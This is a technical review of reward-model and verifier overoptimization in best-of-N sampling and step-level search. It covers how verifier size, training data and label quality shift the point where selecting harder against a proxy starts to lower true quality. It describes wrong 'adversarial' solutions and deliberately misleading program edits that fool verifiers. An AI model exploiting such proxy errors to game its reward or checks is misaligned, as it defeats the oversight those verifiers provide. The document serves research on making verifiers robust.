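The experiment's labels came from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The 1,000 training prompts came from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each. Aouad and colleagues paired these into 300 comparisons per prompt, using each response once. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, and trained the proxies for a single pass over the data.

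To test a proxy, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, measured the average gold score of the best-of-N response at many values of N, and recorded the highest average. They then fitted the peaks for ten values of M with a constant plus a multiple of some function of M. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak height, ln M explained 99.0%, √M explained 80.3%, and M explained 57.1%.

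The poor fits for M and √M show that returns diminish steeply. The choice between √(ln M) and ln M is much less certain, because for M between 600 and 300,000, √(ln M) is almost a straight line in ln M, deviating by at most about 4% of its range. A statistical test could not distinguish the two for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, but it favoured √(ln M) for the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter proxies trained on clean labels.

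The researchers also trained the two smaller proxies on noisy labels. They sampled each label from Bradley-Terry probabilities, so close comparisons were often mislabeled, and 33.6% of the labels changed. The trend held with slightly worse fits, though ln M now fit the smallest proxy marginally better than √(ln M) did. The results also held when they replaced best-of-N with a softer rule that weights every response by the exponential of its proxy score. This rule imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but they did not train a policy.

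The shape of the curve at small data sizes could be affected by how few prompts and updates the proxy was trained with. With 600 comparisons, it was trained on only two prompts and, because the batch size was also 600, received a single update. With 300,000, it was trained on 1,000 prompts and received 500 updates. The repetition test by Gao and colleagues suggests that extra updates alone achieve little, but Aouad and colleagues ran no such control. They also found no sign of a threshold near 2,000 comparisons. This may be because their base models are much newer, since a model that already represents quality well needs fewer examples to learn how to score it.

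The bigger puzzle is why the theory fits at all. In the selection model, data about one response provide no information about another, so a policy gains nothing on responses that no annotator has compared. Every test response in the experiment was new. The training pairs also didn't overlap, and in the selection model such pairs can't be used to distinguish a superb response from one that merely won its only comparison, so the gain would stop at 0.56σ however many pairs the annotator compared. The real proxies did better because they generalize, which the theory represents with the single number p. The close fit is good evidence for the shape of the curve, but little evidence that the proof describes what limits a neural verifier.

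### How far ten times the data moves the onset

In the selection model, any KL budget above ln(1 + 2pM) is wasted, so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the budget grow like ln(pM). With ten times as many comparisons, the budget can grow by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. For best-of-N, whose nominal KL divergence is about ln N − 1, this increase allows ten times as many samples. The table gives worked examples of the upper bound, taking 2pM as the number of compared responses relevant to a typical prompt.

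| Relevant compared responses (2pM) | Usable KL (nats) | Samples N | Largest gain (in σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 270 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2,700 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 27,000 | 4.3 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 270,000 | 4.8 |

The last tenfold increase in training data adds half a standard deviation to the largest possible gain. To get it, a developer has to buy ten times as many labels once and draw ten times as many samples for every prompt. As with verifier size, most of the practical benefit of more data probably comes from a better score at the N the developer already uses.

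These figures are also optimistic, because the strategy that Aouad and colleagues proved to work has √M inside the logarithm. With that strategy, ten times the data adds only 1.15 nats, or 3.2 times the samples.

Neither version has been tested directly, because the paper reports the height of the peak but not its location. An appendix plots full curves for four dataset sizes, but the paper neither lists the best N for each nor fits a law to it. The grid of N values would have made such a law hard to fit anyway. If the onset moved one nat for every nat of ln M, it would shift by 6.2 nats between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, while the whole grid, up to N = 8,192, spans only 8 nats. For the largest datasets, the true peak might lie beyond the grid, in which case the recorded height is a lower bound.

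The heights of the peaks give a hint about their positions if we use the best-of-N formula of Gao and colleagues, R = d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The height of the peak is R* = a·d*/2, so d* = 2R*/a. If *a* stayed the same and R* grew in proportion to √(ln M), the onset in nats would grow in proportion to ln M, which matches the budget rule. But *a* can't stay the same over the whole range, because a reward model that barely beats chance hardly raises the gold score. If *a* rises with data, the onset moves less than the heights suggest.

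### Why the score falls instead of levelling off

A more basic gap in the theory is that overoptimization never occurs in it. Its ideal proxy gives each response the average gold score that the comparisons imply. This proxy is calibrated, so responses it scores at 2 have an average gold score of 2, even after selection. Choosing a response with a higher proxy score therefore can't lower the expected gold score. Once the data can't identify better responses, further optimization uses more samples, but the expected gold score levels off instead of falling.

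Real curves fall because real verifiers confidently overrate some bad responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) analyses this case, measuring a verifier's quality by ε², the average squared gap between proxy and true score on the generator's ordinary output. Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it overrates one kind of bad answer by one point, and the generator writes such an answer once in 10,000 tries. Then ε² is only 0.0001, but with 10,000 samples per prompt, at least one such answer appears on 63% of prompts.

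More generally, best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as it was, so the error it runs into can grow like √N · ε. Against this, the chance of having missed the good answers shrinks. With constants and logarithms left out, Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall from a good reference policy by

C/N + √N · ε,

where C is large if the generator seldom writes the answers that the reference policy prefers. The first term falls with N and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when N is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives an onset followed by a real decline.

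Huang and colleagues don't vary the verifier's training data, so relating the best N to the amount of data requires an assumption about how fast ε shrinks. If the squared error falls in proportion to 1/M, as it does in simple statistical models, the best N grows as the cube root of M.

| Basis of the estimate | Extra nats from ten times the data | Factor in samples |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound of Aouad and colleagues | 2.3 | 10 |
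| Proven strategy of Aouad and colleagues | 1.15 | 3.2 |
| Huang and colleagues, if ε² falls as 1/M | 0.77 | 2.2 |

In all three, the onset in nats grows in proportion to ln M, and only the multiplier differs. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would add between 1.5 and 4.6 nats. The lower figure could be smaller still, because a neural verifier's error may fall more slowly than 1/M. On the other hand, Huang and colleagues prove only that best-of-N can do this badly on some problems, and they acknowledge that their bounds may be conservative.

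The analysis also covers an easier case, in which the generator is never much less likely than the reference policy to write any given answer. A moderate number of samples is then enough to find the good answers, and the best N grows only with ln(1/ε). Better training data would make the verifier's choices more accurate at every N but would hardly move the onset.

Other models allow a much larger shift. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2025) solved a toy problem in which the answer is a number and the verifier prefers numbers close to its own, possibly mistaken, estimate. With unlimited samples, strict selection returns the verifier's estimate. If that estimate is close enough to the truth, the error in the selected answer falls steadily as samples are added. Otherwise, the error is lowest at some finite number of samples. A verifier that improved past that boundary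 would have no onset. However, the range of estimates that produce no onset shrinks as selection gets stricter, and best-of-N is the strictest case. The model also can't show how quickly the onset would move as the verifier's training data grew, because the training data in the model are the generator's.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models best-of-N by comparing the highest-scoring correct answers with the highest-scoring wrong ones. If scores are normally distributed, overoptimization can appear when the scores of wrong answers are widely spread. In an invented example, half the answers are correct, with scores averaging 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while the wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Accuracy peaks at about 87% near N = 25, then falls because the highest scores increasingly belong to wrong answers.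 If more training data widened the gap between the averages from 2 to 2.5, the peak would move to about N = 60; if it instead cut the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores from 1.5 to 1.25, the peak would move to several thousand samples.

The amount of data may matter less than which errors the data remove. Comparisons that mostly improve how the verifier scores typical answers would raise its accuracy and shift the onset modestly. The onset could shift much further, with little visible change in average accuracy, if the comparisons corrected the verifier's scores for the rare wrong answers it overrates.

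### What counts as more data

A developer can expand a verifier's training data with new problems, more solutions to the same problems, or better labels. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared the first two for mathematics. It either used all 11,000 available problems and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40, or kept 40 solutions per problem and varied the number of problems. When the two sets were the same size (for example, 5 solutions to every problem and 40 solutions to an eighth of them), the set with more problems gave the better verifier. Its advantage was larger when the verifier chose among 64 solutions than among 4. This suggests that variety matters more as selection gets stronger, but the comparison covered only these two sample counts and reported no decline at either, so it doesn't show where overoptimization begins.

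Aouad and colleagues also grew their data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their law may describe the value of new prompts. Collecting ten times as many comparisons on the same thousand prompts might help less than the law implies.

The way pairs are chosen also affects how many are needed. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) built each training pair by sampling several responses and matching the best with either a random one or the worst. With 16 samples per pair, 2,048 pairs trained a reward model to the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs built from two samples each. This took a quarter as many pairs but twice as many sampled responses (32,768 instead of 16,384). The advantage would be smaller with human annotators, because finding the best of 16 responses by pairwise comparison takes 15 judgements. The study measured accuracy on ordinary test pairs and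 did not optimize against the reward models.

Cleaner labels act partly like extra data. If a random quarter of the labels are flipped, a response that should win every comparison wins only 75%, which halves its lead over an even split. Detecting a lead half as large takes roughly four times as many comparisons. By this estimate, removing the noise would be worth a fourfold increase in data, or at most 1.4 nats under the budget rule of Aouad and colleagues. Coste and colleagues may have seen a larger effect. The average of their five 44-million-parameter reward models showed no overoptimization up to 12,500 samples without label noise, but did show it when a quarter of the labels were flipped. They didn't report the shift in nats, so it's unclear whether noise does more damage than a fourfold cut in data would.

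Fresh labels on the optimized policy's own output may be worth the most. Gao and colleagues considered a developer who stops reinforcement learning at intervals, collects new comparisons on what the policy now writes, and trains a new reward model before continuing. Suppose that *a* and *b* are the same in every round and that the distances d add up. With k rounds of length d/k, the reinforcement learning formula becomes

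R = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k).

Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at k times its former distance and height. Because KL divergence is the square of d, two rounds would quadruple the onset in nats. An onset of 10 nats would rise by 30, far more than anything in the table of estimates above, although nats under reinforcement learning and under best-of-N are not directly comparable. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, and they expected the formula to fail when the rounds become too short. The calculation does show that a larger batch of old comparisons lacks any example of the text that optimization will eventually produce.

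## What do outcome verifiers for mathematics and code show?

Outcome verifiers for mathematics provided an early and clear example of overoptimization, with accuracy rising up to about 400 samples per problem and then falling. More recent studies mostly find that larger trained verifiers, and verifiers trained on more problems, pick better solutions from a fixed number of candidates. Most of these studies compare verifiers at a single small N, so they provide much less evidence about when overoptimization begins. In the one comparison below that continues past a peak, the larger verifier reaches its peak at a smaller N.

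For mathematics and code, the true score comes from an answer key or from running the code against tests, so it can't share the verifier's errors the way a gold model's score can.

### The peak at 400 samples

Cobbe and colleagues trained the GSM8K verifiers for a single pass on about 750,000 labelled solutions, 100 for each of about 7,500 problems. They then had a 6-billion-parameter verifier choose among increasing numbers of solutions to each test problem. Accuracy improved up to 400 solutions and then declined. They argue that a larger search is more likely to find "adversarial" solutions, wrong ones that fool the verifier, and that this risk eventually outweighs the benefit of searching.

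A hypothetical problem shows how drawing more samples can lower accuracy. Suppose the generator solves it once in 20 tries, and once in 1,000 tries writes a wrong solution that the verifier scores above every correct one. With 100 samples, the chance of having at least one correct solution is 99.4%, and the chance of also having one of these high-scoring wrong solutions is 10%. The second chance rises to 33% at 400 samples and 96% at 3,200. After the first hundred samples, drawing more for this problem increases almost only the risk that the verifier picks a wrong solution. Harder problems still gain from more samples, so average accuracy peaks where the losses on some problems start to exceed the gains on others.

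The figure of 400 is approximate, because the test had only about 1,000 problems. More importantly, the paper reports this curve for only one verifier size, with no matching curve for the 175-billion-parameter verifier or for a 6-billion-parameter one trained on fewer problems. The experiment therefore shows that overoptimization happens with outcome verifiers, but not whether size or data delays it. The researchers also didn't vary the number of training solutions per problem in this test, so it's unclear whether training on 400 solutions to each problem would have delayed the peak.

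### Why small training sets fail

For most other experiments, Cobbe and colleagues used 100 samples per problem, which captured most of the benefit with modest compute. They compared this with plain fine-tuning, where the generator answers once. The verifier helped a great deal, but only with enough training problems. On the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one.

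The researchers attribute this to memorization. If the answer to a training problem is 18, all its correct solutions end in 18, so a verifier can label all hundred solutions correctly by remembering that number, which doesn't help on a new problem. With a small training set, the verifier memorizes answers before it learns anything general about correct reasoning.

The 175-billion-parameter verifiers needed fewer training problems than the 6-billion ones to overtake fine-tuning. This looks like evidence that size can stand in for data, but in this comparison the generator grew along with the verifier, and the 175-billion result comes from a single run. (The paper also varies the two sizes separately, and there the generator's size mattered more.)

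Verifiers trained on few problems may also have failed because their onset was well below 100 samples, so they were already past their peak in this test. Choosing among 10 solutions might then have worked better than choosing among 100, and the data sweep would contain a large shift in the onset that nobody measured. Accuracy at a single N can't distinguish this from a verifier that is bad at every N.

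Two design choices also reduced memorization. The default verifier scores a solution after every token, so it must judge the start before the final answer appears. This may be why it overfitted less than the version that scores only whole solutions. But with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, the solution-level verifier performed about as well. Much of the advantage of token-level scores may therefore have come from making memorization harder. Cobbe and colleagues didn't report how either change affected the peak.

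### Verifiers that read the generator's internal states

Some recent outcome verifiers are tiny because they use the generator's hidden states instead of the solution's text. A hidden state is a long list of numbers that the generator computes at each token, and it carries some information about whether the reasoning is going well. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, trained a network of about 2 million parameters to score solutions from the hidden states at the end of each reasoning step. They trained it on 64 sampled solutions per problem, labelled by final answer.

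They varied the number of training problems for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 generator. On GSM8K, going from 25 problems to 500 raised best-of-8 accuracy from 83.4% to 86.2%. The chance that the verifier ranked a random correct solution above a random wrong one for the same problem rose from 61% to 72%. On MATH-500, a harder set, going from 10 problems to 125 raised accuracy from 75.5% to 77.8%. The GSM8K gain of about 3 points from twenty times the data is real but not large, given that the paper's other best-of-8 results for what appears to be the same setup range from 84.8% to 86.3%.

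This sweep could not have found an onset, because every verifier chose among only eight solutions. A separate test kept the verifier fixed and increased the number of solutions to 64. With the same generator, GSM8K accuracy was 84.8%, 84.3%, 84.4% and 85.6% at 8, 16, 32 and 64 solutions. The curves for larger generators and for MATH-500 were about as flat, changing by 0 to 1.2 points between 8 and 64 solutions. Li and Zhu suggest that many of the solution pools were already near the best accuracy that any selection could reach. That is plausible for the 14-billion-parameter generator on GSM8K, where accuracy was 96%, but less so for the smallest generator on MATH-500, where it was about 76%. A curve can also be flat because the effects of new correct solutions and new misleading ones offset each other.

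Verifier size made no consistent difference. Li and Zhu compared scoring networks of 0.40, 0.67 and 2.12 million parameters on eight combinations of generator and problem set, and none of the three was best on all eight. The accuracies for the largest network match the paper's 64-sample results, so the comparison probably used 64 samples. The verifier's input mattered more. A network of 2.56 million parameters that read only the text scored 82.2% on GSM8K, compared with about 86% for those that read hidden states. The full verifier also matched or beat a 55-million-parameter text verifier in 15 of 16 settings. Parameter counts mean little here because the generator has already done most of the computation that the verifier relies on.

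In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained their verifiers on 224 problems with 64 solutions each. They justified the number of problems with a test in which doubling it to 448 brought no improvement, but the test is too noisy to establish a plateau. It used only their simplest baseline, a two-layer network called Probe, and involved no best-of-N selection. It measured the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better). On AIME competition problems, the score was 0.0833 with 56 training problems, 0.0809 with 224 and 0.0812 with 448. Elsewhere in the paper, the same baseline's Brier score on AIME has a standard deviation of 0.0147 across random seeds, six times the whole range of these scores.

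The paper's best-of-N results are more informative, because one of them passes a peak. Kim and colleagues compared Probe with a verifier made of a full transformer layer, a much larger network. Both scored one solution at a time, and both learned from the same problems. A third design, the multi-sequence verifier, used the same transformer layer but read all the candidates together. These are the accuracies on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, where a single sample from the generator was right 41.1% of the time:

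| Verifier | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (two-layer network) | 47.3% | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| Transformer layer, one solution at a time | 46.8% | 49.0% | 46.3% |
| Transformer layer, all candidates together | 47.5% | 51.5% | 53.7% |

Overoptimization began somewhere between 4 and 64 samples for the transformer layer that scored solutions one at a time, while the smaller Probe was still improving at 64. This counts against the idea that larger verifiers peak later, although the two verifiers differ in more than size. It fits the memorization explanation, since 224 problems may be too few to train the larger network well. On AIME, however, the same transformer verifier kept improving, from 43.3% at 16 samples to 46.2% at 64. The onset therefore depends on both the verifier and the problem set, so a claim that a verifier "peaks at 16" should specify the problem set.

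With the same amount of training data, the multi-sequence verifier, which processes all the candidates together, showed no decline within the range tested. It can take into account how many other solutions reached the same answer, and it averages its scores over solutions that agree, so one overrated solution counts for less. However, Kim and colleagues trained a separate verifier for each N, so its row in the table doesn't show how a single verifier behaves as optimization pressure increases.

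### Size without training

A large model that has not been trained as a verifier can do worse than a much smaller one that has. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) sampled 16 solutions to each of 184 hard geometry problems. The trained verifiers learned from 31,701 labelled examples to predict whether a solution's final number was right. For each answer, Yue and Qu added up the verifier's weighted scores for all solutions that reached it, then chose the answer with the highest total.

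| Method | Accuracy at 16 samples |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, no verifier | 42.9% |
| 32-billion-parameter verifier, untrained | 46.2–47.8% |
| 7-billion-parameter verifier, trained | 53.4% |
| 32-billion-parameter verifier, trained | 57.6% |

Training added about 10 points at the larger size. With the same training, the larger verifier scored about 4 points higher than the smaller one, a difference of about eight problems out of 184, and no test comparing individual training runs found a statistically significant difference. The kind of training data also mattered. A 7-billion-parameter verifier trained only on easier problems scored 46.2% on the hard ones, no better than the untrained larger model.

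Yue and Qu compared the two sizes only at 16 samples, so their comparison can't show which has the later onset. They did test the 7-billion-parameter verifier with 1 to 16 samples on a separate set of 441 problems, most of which a standard geometry solver had failed to solve. Accuracy was 36.8% at 4 samples, 37.9% at 8 and 38.0% at 16. Meanwhile, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in the pool rose from 49.5% to 68.9%.

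Going from 8 samples to 16 corrected the chosen answer in 42 cases and spoiled it in 39, and these nearly equal counts explain the flat stretch. Overoptimization begins when more answers are spoiled than corrected, so this verifier may have been close to the onset, but the experiment stopped at 16 samples.

Adding data from the difficult set did not reliably help. The researchers trained verifiers on solutions to 300 of its problems and tested them on 81 others, where the existing verifier scored 39.5%. Eight passes over the data led to memorization and a score of 35.8%, the same as after a single pass. With a different training objective, ranking solutions to the same problem, the verifier scored 44.4% but lost 9 points on the original hard set. Each of the 81 problems is worth 1.2 points, so the differences on this test amount to three or four problems. The loss on the original hard set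 is larger and suggests that a verifier can gain on one kind of problem by getting worse at another.

Yue and Qu also checked whether correct answers came with sound reasoning. They gave GPT-5.4 one solution with the correct answer for each of 195 problems, without telling it whether the answers were correct, and it judged only 12 to be properly supported. Some rejections were probably too strict, because about 12% of them depended on details of the diagram that the text didn't specify. Still, if most correct answers rest on bad arguments, final-answer accuracy may peak at a different point from the quality of the reasoning.

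### Code verifiers from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters

The clearest size comparison among these studies concerns code. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained verifiers with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters to pick the one fully correct program from a list of two to five. The verifiers couldn't run the programs. They wrote up to about 16,000 tokens of reasoning before choosing, and reinforcement learning rewarded them for correct choices. All three sizes trained on the same pool of 50,000 lists. Random guessing would pick the correct program 32.1% of the time.

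| Test lists | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training lists | 49.6% | 74.8% | 88.0% |
| Programs by stronger generators | 46.1% | 67.3% | 83.7% |
| Wrong programs that pass 70–90% of tests | 40.7% | 53.1% | 66.8% |
| Programs edited to mislead the verifier | 41.0% | 65.0% | 83.7% |

Larger verifiers were more accurate in every row, but size reduced some weaknesses more than others. The misleading edits, which made wrong programs look better and correct ones look worse, lowered the 7-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy by 10 points and the 14-billion one's by only 4. Wrong programs that were nearly right lowered the accuracy of both by more than 20 points. This second weakness is probably more serious for best-of-N, because a capable generator will produce many programs that fail only a few tests.

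Size also helped more when the verifiers wrote long reasoning. From the smallest verifier to the largest, average accuracy over the four tests was 35.4%, 50.1% and 54.3% with short reasoning, and 44.4%, 65.1% and 80.5% with long reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter verifier with long reasoning was more accurate than the 14-billion one with short reasoning.

These lists can't show when overoptimization begins, because each contains exactly one correct program and a longer list only adds wrong ones. In real best-of-N sampling, extra samples include more correct programs as well as more misleading ones, and the onset depends on the balance between the two. Venkatkrishna and colleagues also trained verifiers of every size on the same amount of data, so the lists can't show the effect of data either.

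The table sets out what each comparison of verifier size or data could have detected.

| Study | What changed | Candidates per problem | Could it locate an onset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | Training problems; size of generator and verifier together | 100 | No, one value of N |
| Li and Zhu | Training problems | 8 | No, one value of N |
| Li and Zhu | Verifier size | Probably 64 | No, one value of N |
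| Kim and colleagues | Training problems | None selected | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Verifier design and size | 4, 16 and 64 | Roughly, if it falls below 64 |
| Yue and Qu | Verifier size and training | 16 | No, one value of N |
| Venkatkrishna and colleagues | Verifier size | 2 to 5 | No, one correct program per list |

### Voting changes the onset too

Letting several high-scoring solutions vote on the answer can also weaken overoptimization, without any change to the verifier. Cobbe and colleagues found that voting worked best among the top 3 to 5 solutions with 100 samples, and among roughly the top 30 with 3,200. Correct solutions share an answer, while overrated wrong ones often reach different answers, so a few correct solutions can outvote a wrong one that the verifier overrated. The good results from the top 30 at 3,200 samples suggest that the verifier's ranking was still useful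 and that its worst errors were in the very highest-ranked solutions.

The OlympiadBench results show the effect more directly. The transformer verifier's accuracy fell from 49.0% at 16 samples to 46.3% at 64. When Kim and colleagues added up the same verifier's scores for each distinct answer, using the same solutions, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 52.1% over the same range. But at 64 samples, voting lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter verifier from another developer on all five problem sets.

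Voting does worst when the correct answer is rare. In Yue and Qu's 16-sample pools from the difficult set, when exactly one solution was correct, taking the top-scoring solution found it 14.8% of the time and weighted voting found it 4.9% of the time. With three or more correct solutions, weighted voting was ahead by 75.6% to 67.7%. Large searches are most valuable on problems that the generator rarely solves, and voting is most likely to discard the right answer on those problems. Code also has no short final answer to count, so a system would have to run the programs and group them by their outputs.

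## What do process verifiers show?

Process verifiers are less prone to overoptimization than outcome verifiers when they choose among finished solutions. They are more prone to it when they guide step-level search, and widening that search often stops improving results early. Larger process verifiers usually give better results, with diminishing returns, but the evidence that size delays the onset of overoptimization comes mainly from one pair of models in the same family.

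### A score at every step

In best-of-N, step scores offer some protection against overoptimization, because a wrong solution is selected only if it scores well at every step, including the one with the mistake. In step-level search, they put correct solutions at risk, because a solution is discarded if it scores too low at any step.

Joo and Klabjan (2026) prove in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* that the risk of removing every sound path compounds with each cut the search makes. If that risk is 3% per cut, the search fails on 26% of ten-step solutions and 46% of twenty-step solutions. A verifier that halves the risk per cut can handle solutions twice as long with about the same failure rate.

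Generating more candidates at each step makes it more likely that at least one is sound, but also adds wrong ones that the verifier may overrate. Joo and Klabjan conclude that keeping several paths reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

How wide should a search be, then, for a given verifier? Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive a rule. Suppose that one of n candidates is correct, that its true quality is Δ above that of the others, and that every score carries a bell-curve error with standard deviation σ. The best of the n − 1 wrong candidates then scores about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) above their average. It catches up with the correct one when

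n = 1 + e^(Δ²/(2σ²)).

The limit is about 8 candidates when Δ/σ is 2, about 91 when it is 3, and about 3,000 when it is 4. Cutting the verifier's noise by a quarter would raise the ratio from 3 to 4 and allow about 33 times as many candidates.

This implies a far larger benefit from better verifiers than the earlier estimates for training data, but the formula assumes that only one candidate is correct, however many the generator writes. Dalal and colleagues therefore present it as a conservative limit. If a fixed share of the candidates were correct, accuracy would rise towards 100% under the same assumptions, and there would be no onset of overoptimization.

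Their experiment does support the idea that a wider search can help when the scorer is better. They ran beam search with three generators of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. They scored candidates with either a 7-billion-parameter process verifier or perplexity, a measure of how predictable the generator finds its own text. With the process verifier, widening the search from one path to four (16 candidates per step) raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. With perplexity, accuracy stayed the same for one generator and fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the other two. Accuracy with the process verifier was still rising at the widest setting, but the researchers stopped there because a single run took about a week on one GPU for each subject.

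### Process and outcome labels up to 1,860 samples

The best evidence that step labels delay the onset of overoptimization comes from a 2023 study by Lightman and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4 into an outcome verifier and a process verifier, and had each choose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem (about 6.5 nats of optimization) for 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The process verifier chose correct solutions more often at every number of samples, and its lead widened as that number grew. With 1,860 samples, it chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome verifier did only slightly better than taking the most common answer.

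The researchers also split the problems into five groups by how often the generator solved them. In the easiest group, the outcome verifier's accuracy fell slightly as N increased, while the process verifier's did not. It makes sense for overoptimization to start early in this group, because extra samples add little except the risk that the verifier will choose a wrong answer. But each group has only 100 problems, so a few of them could account for the slight fall.

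The outcome verifier also learned from about ten times as many solutions, drawn at random, while the process verifier learned mostly from wrong solutions that an earlier verifier had scored highly. The process verifier's advantage could therefore come from the choice of solutions as well as from the step labels.

To separate the two, Lightman and colleagues trained much smaller verifiers on identical solutions and changed only the labels. The base models had used roughly 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4. The large process verifier stood in for human labellers and counted a step as wrong if it gave more than a 20% probability to a negative label. The small verifiers learned from 1 to 200 solutions per problem, with one of three kinds of label:

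- the position of the first mistake, according to the large verifier
- whether the solution contains any mistake, according to the large verifier
- whether the final answer is right.

In the test, each small verifier chose among 500 solutions. Verifiers trained on labels that located the mistake did best at every amount of data. For a fully correct solution, these labels carry the same information as an outcome label, which covers the solution as a whole, so their advantage must come from incorrect solutions. An outcome label indicates only that an incorrect solution has an error somewhere, which is of little use on hard problems, where most solutions contain one.

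Labels from final-answer checks gave worse results than the large verifier's labels on whole solutions, probably because the checks pass bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. More labels from these checks would reinforce that error.

The data sweep used only best-of-500, so it doesn't show how far the extra solutions moved the peak. A separate comparison across values of N used only the verifiers trained on 200 solutions per problem.

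### Labelling convincing mistakes first

If overoptimization comes from wrong solutions with high scores, labelling those solutions might reduce it. Lightman and colleagues tested this at small scale. They trained a preliminary verifier on one solution per problem, then used it to score 1,000 more solutions per problem. Of the solutions they chose to label, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with a wrong final answer, and the rest were the highest-scoring of those that remained.

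The researchers compared the slopes of accuracy against data volume and estimated that choosing labels this way was 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random. If the selected labels were only equivalent to 2.6 times as many random ones, the budget rule of Aouad and colleagues would allow at most one extra nat of optimization. The gain could be larger because these labels target the errors that optimization against the verifier finds, but nobody measured the onset of overoptimization with and without them.

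The verifier trained on 200 solutions per problem performed slightly below the trend, perhaps because selecting a fifth of the pool left too little variety among them. Retraining the preliminary verifier as labels came in should have exposed new mistakes, but the process was unstable and did not improve the final verifiers.

The large verifier also missed some errors, even though its human labels came mainly from repeated rounds of this kind of selection. In one problem, Alice and Bob have identical bags, each holding one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up the same. The generator counted five favourable outcomes out of thirty, one per colour. There are actually ten, because Bob has two balls of the right colour to choose from. The large verifier accepted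 the wrong count. The step reads naturally, and catching the error requires redoing the count.

### Larger process verifiers and different labels

*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of sizes, with process verifiers built from seven Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose quickly with verifier size among the smaller models and more slowly among the larger ones.

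Diminishing returns in accuracy don't necessarily mean diminishing returns in robustness. A verifier can't pick a correct solution that isn't in the pool, so accuracy has to level off as verifiers approach the limit this sets. Two large verifiers might have almost equal accuracy with a small pool but differ a lot with a large one. Chen and colleagues didn't report a separate curve over pool size N for each verifier size.

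*GenPRM* (2025) shows a similar slowdown on a different measure, how well process verifiers find errors in given solutions. Its verifiers write out their reasoning before judging a step. Increasing their size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the score from 57.3 to 75.2 in one setting and from 63.4 to 80.5 in another, but going to 32 billion added little. Returns to training data also slowed between a quarter of the data and all of it. The test involves no search, so it measures accuracy on ordinary mistakes and not on mistakes that search has selected for high scores.

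Chen and colleagues found a less regular pattern during training, in which accuracy stayed flat at first, jumped, and then climbed slowly. A researcher who compared only small training runs might miss the jump and wrongly conclude that more training doesn't help. Because Chen and colleagues made several passes over the training data, the jump may depend as much on the number of updates as on the number of distinct labels.

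The source of the labels matters too. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between human labels, which are accurate but scarce, and automatic labels, which are plentiful but carry the errors of whatever produced them. Chen and colleagues compared 400,000 examples from each of three sets: the human-labelled PRM800K, the automatically labelled Math-Shepherd, and a mixture of the two that kept only steps where several language models agreed on the location of the error. The filtered mixture gave the best accuracy at every N. Accuracy was still improving with N, so the comparison doesn't locate an onset, but it does show that the number of labels alone doesn't adequately describe a training set.

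### Where step-level search falls behind

Yu and colleagues increased the amount of step-level search and compared it with drawing more independent solutions. Their generators and verifiers came from Mistral and DeepSeekMath, each with 7 billion parameters. They tested process verifiers and outcome value models, which learn from final answers to predict whether a partial solution will lead to a correct answer.

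The experiments measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. With one finished solution, search guided by a process verifier beat independent sampling by more than 20 points on GSM8K. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and with 32 it trailed by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 on MATH. Search guided by outcome value models trailed by about 10 points on GSM8K and 20 on MATH.

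The table gives the difference in coverage between search and independent sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. Level 1 is the easiest.

| MATH problems | Process verifier, 1 solution | Process verifier, 32 solutions | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +8.5 | −11.6 | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 2 | +18.9 | −24.4 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
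| Level 3 | +12.1 | −42.5 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 4 | +13.5 | −43.8 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
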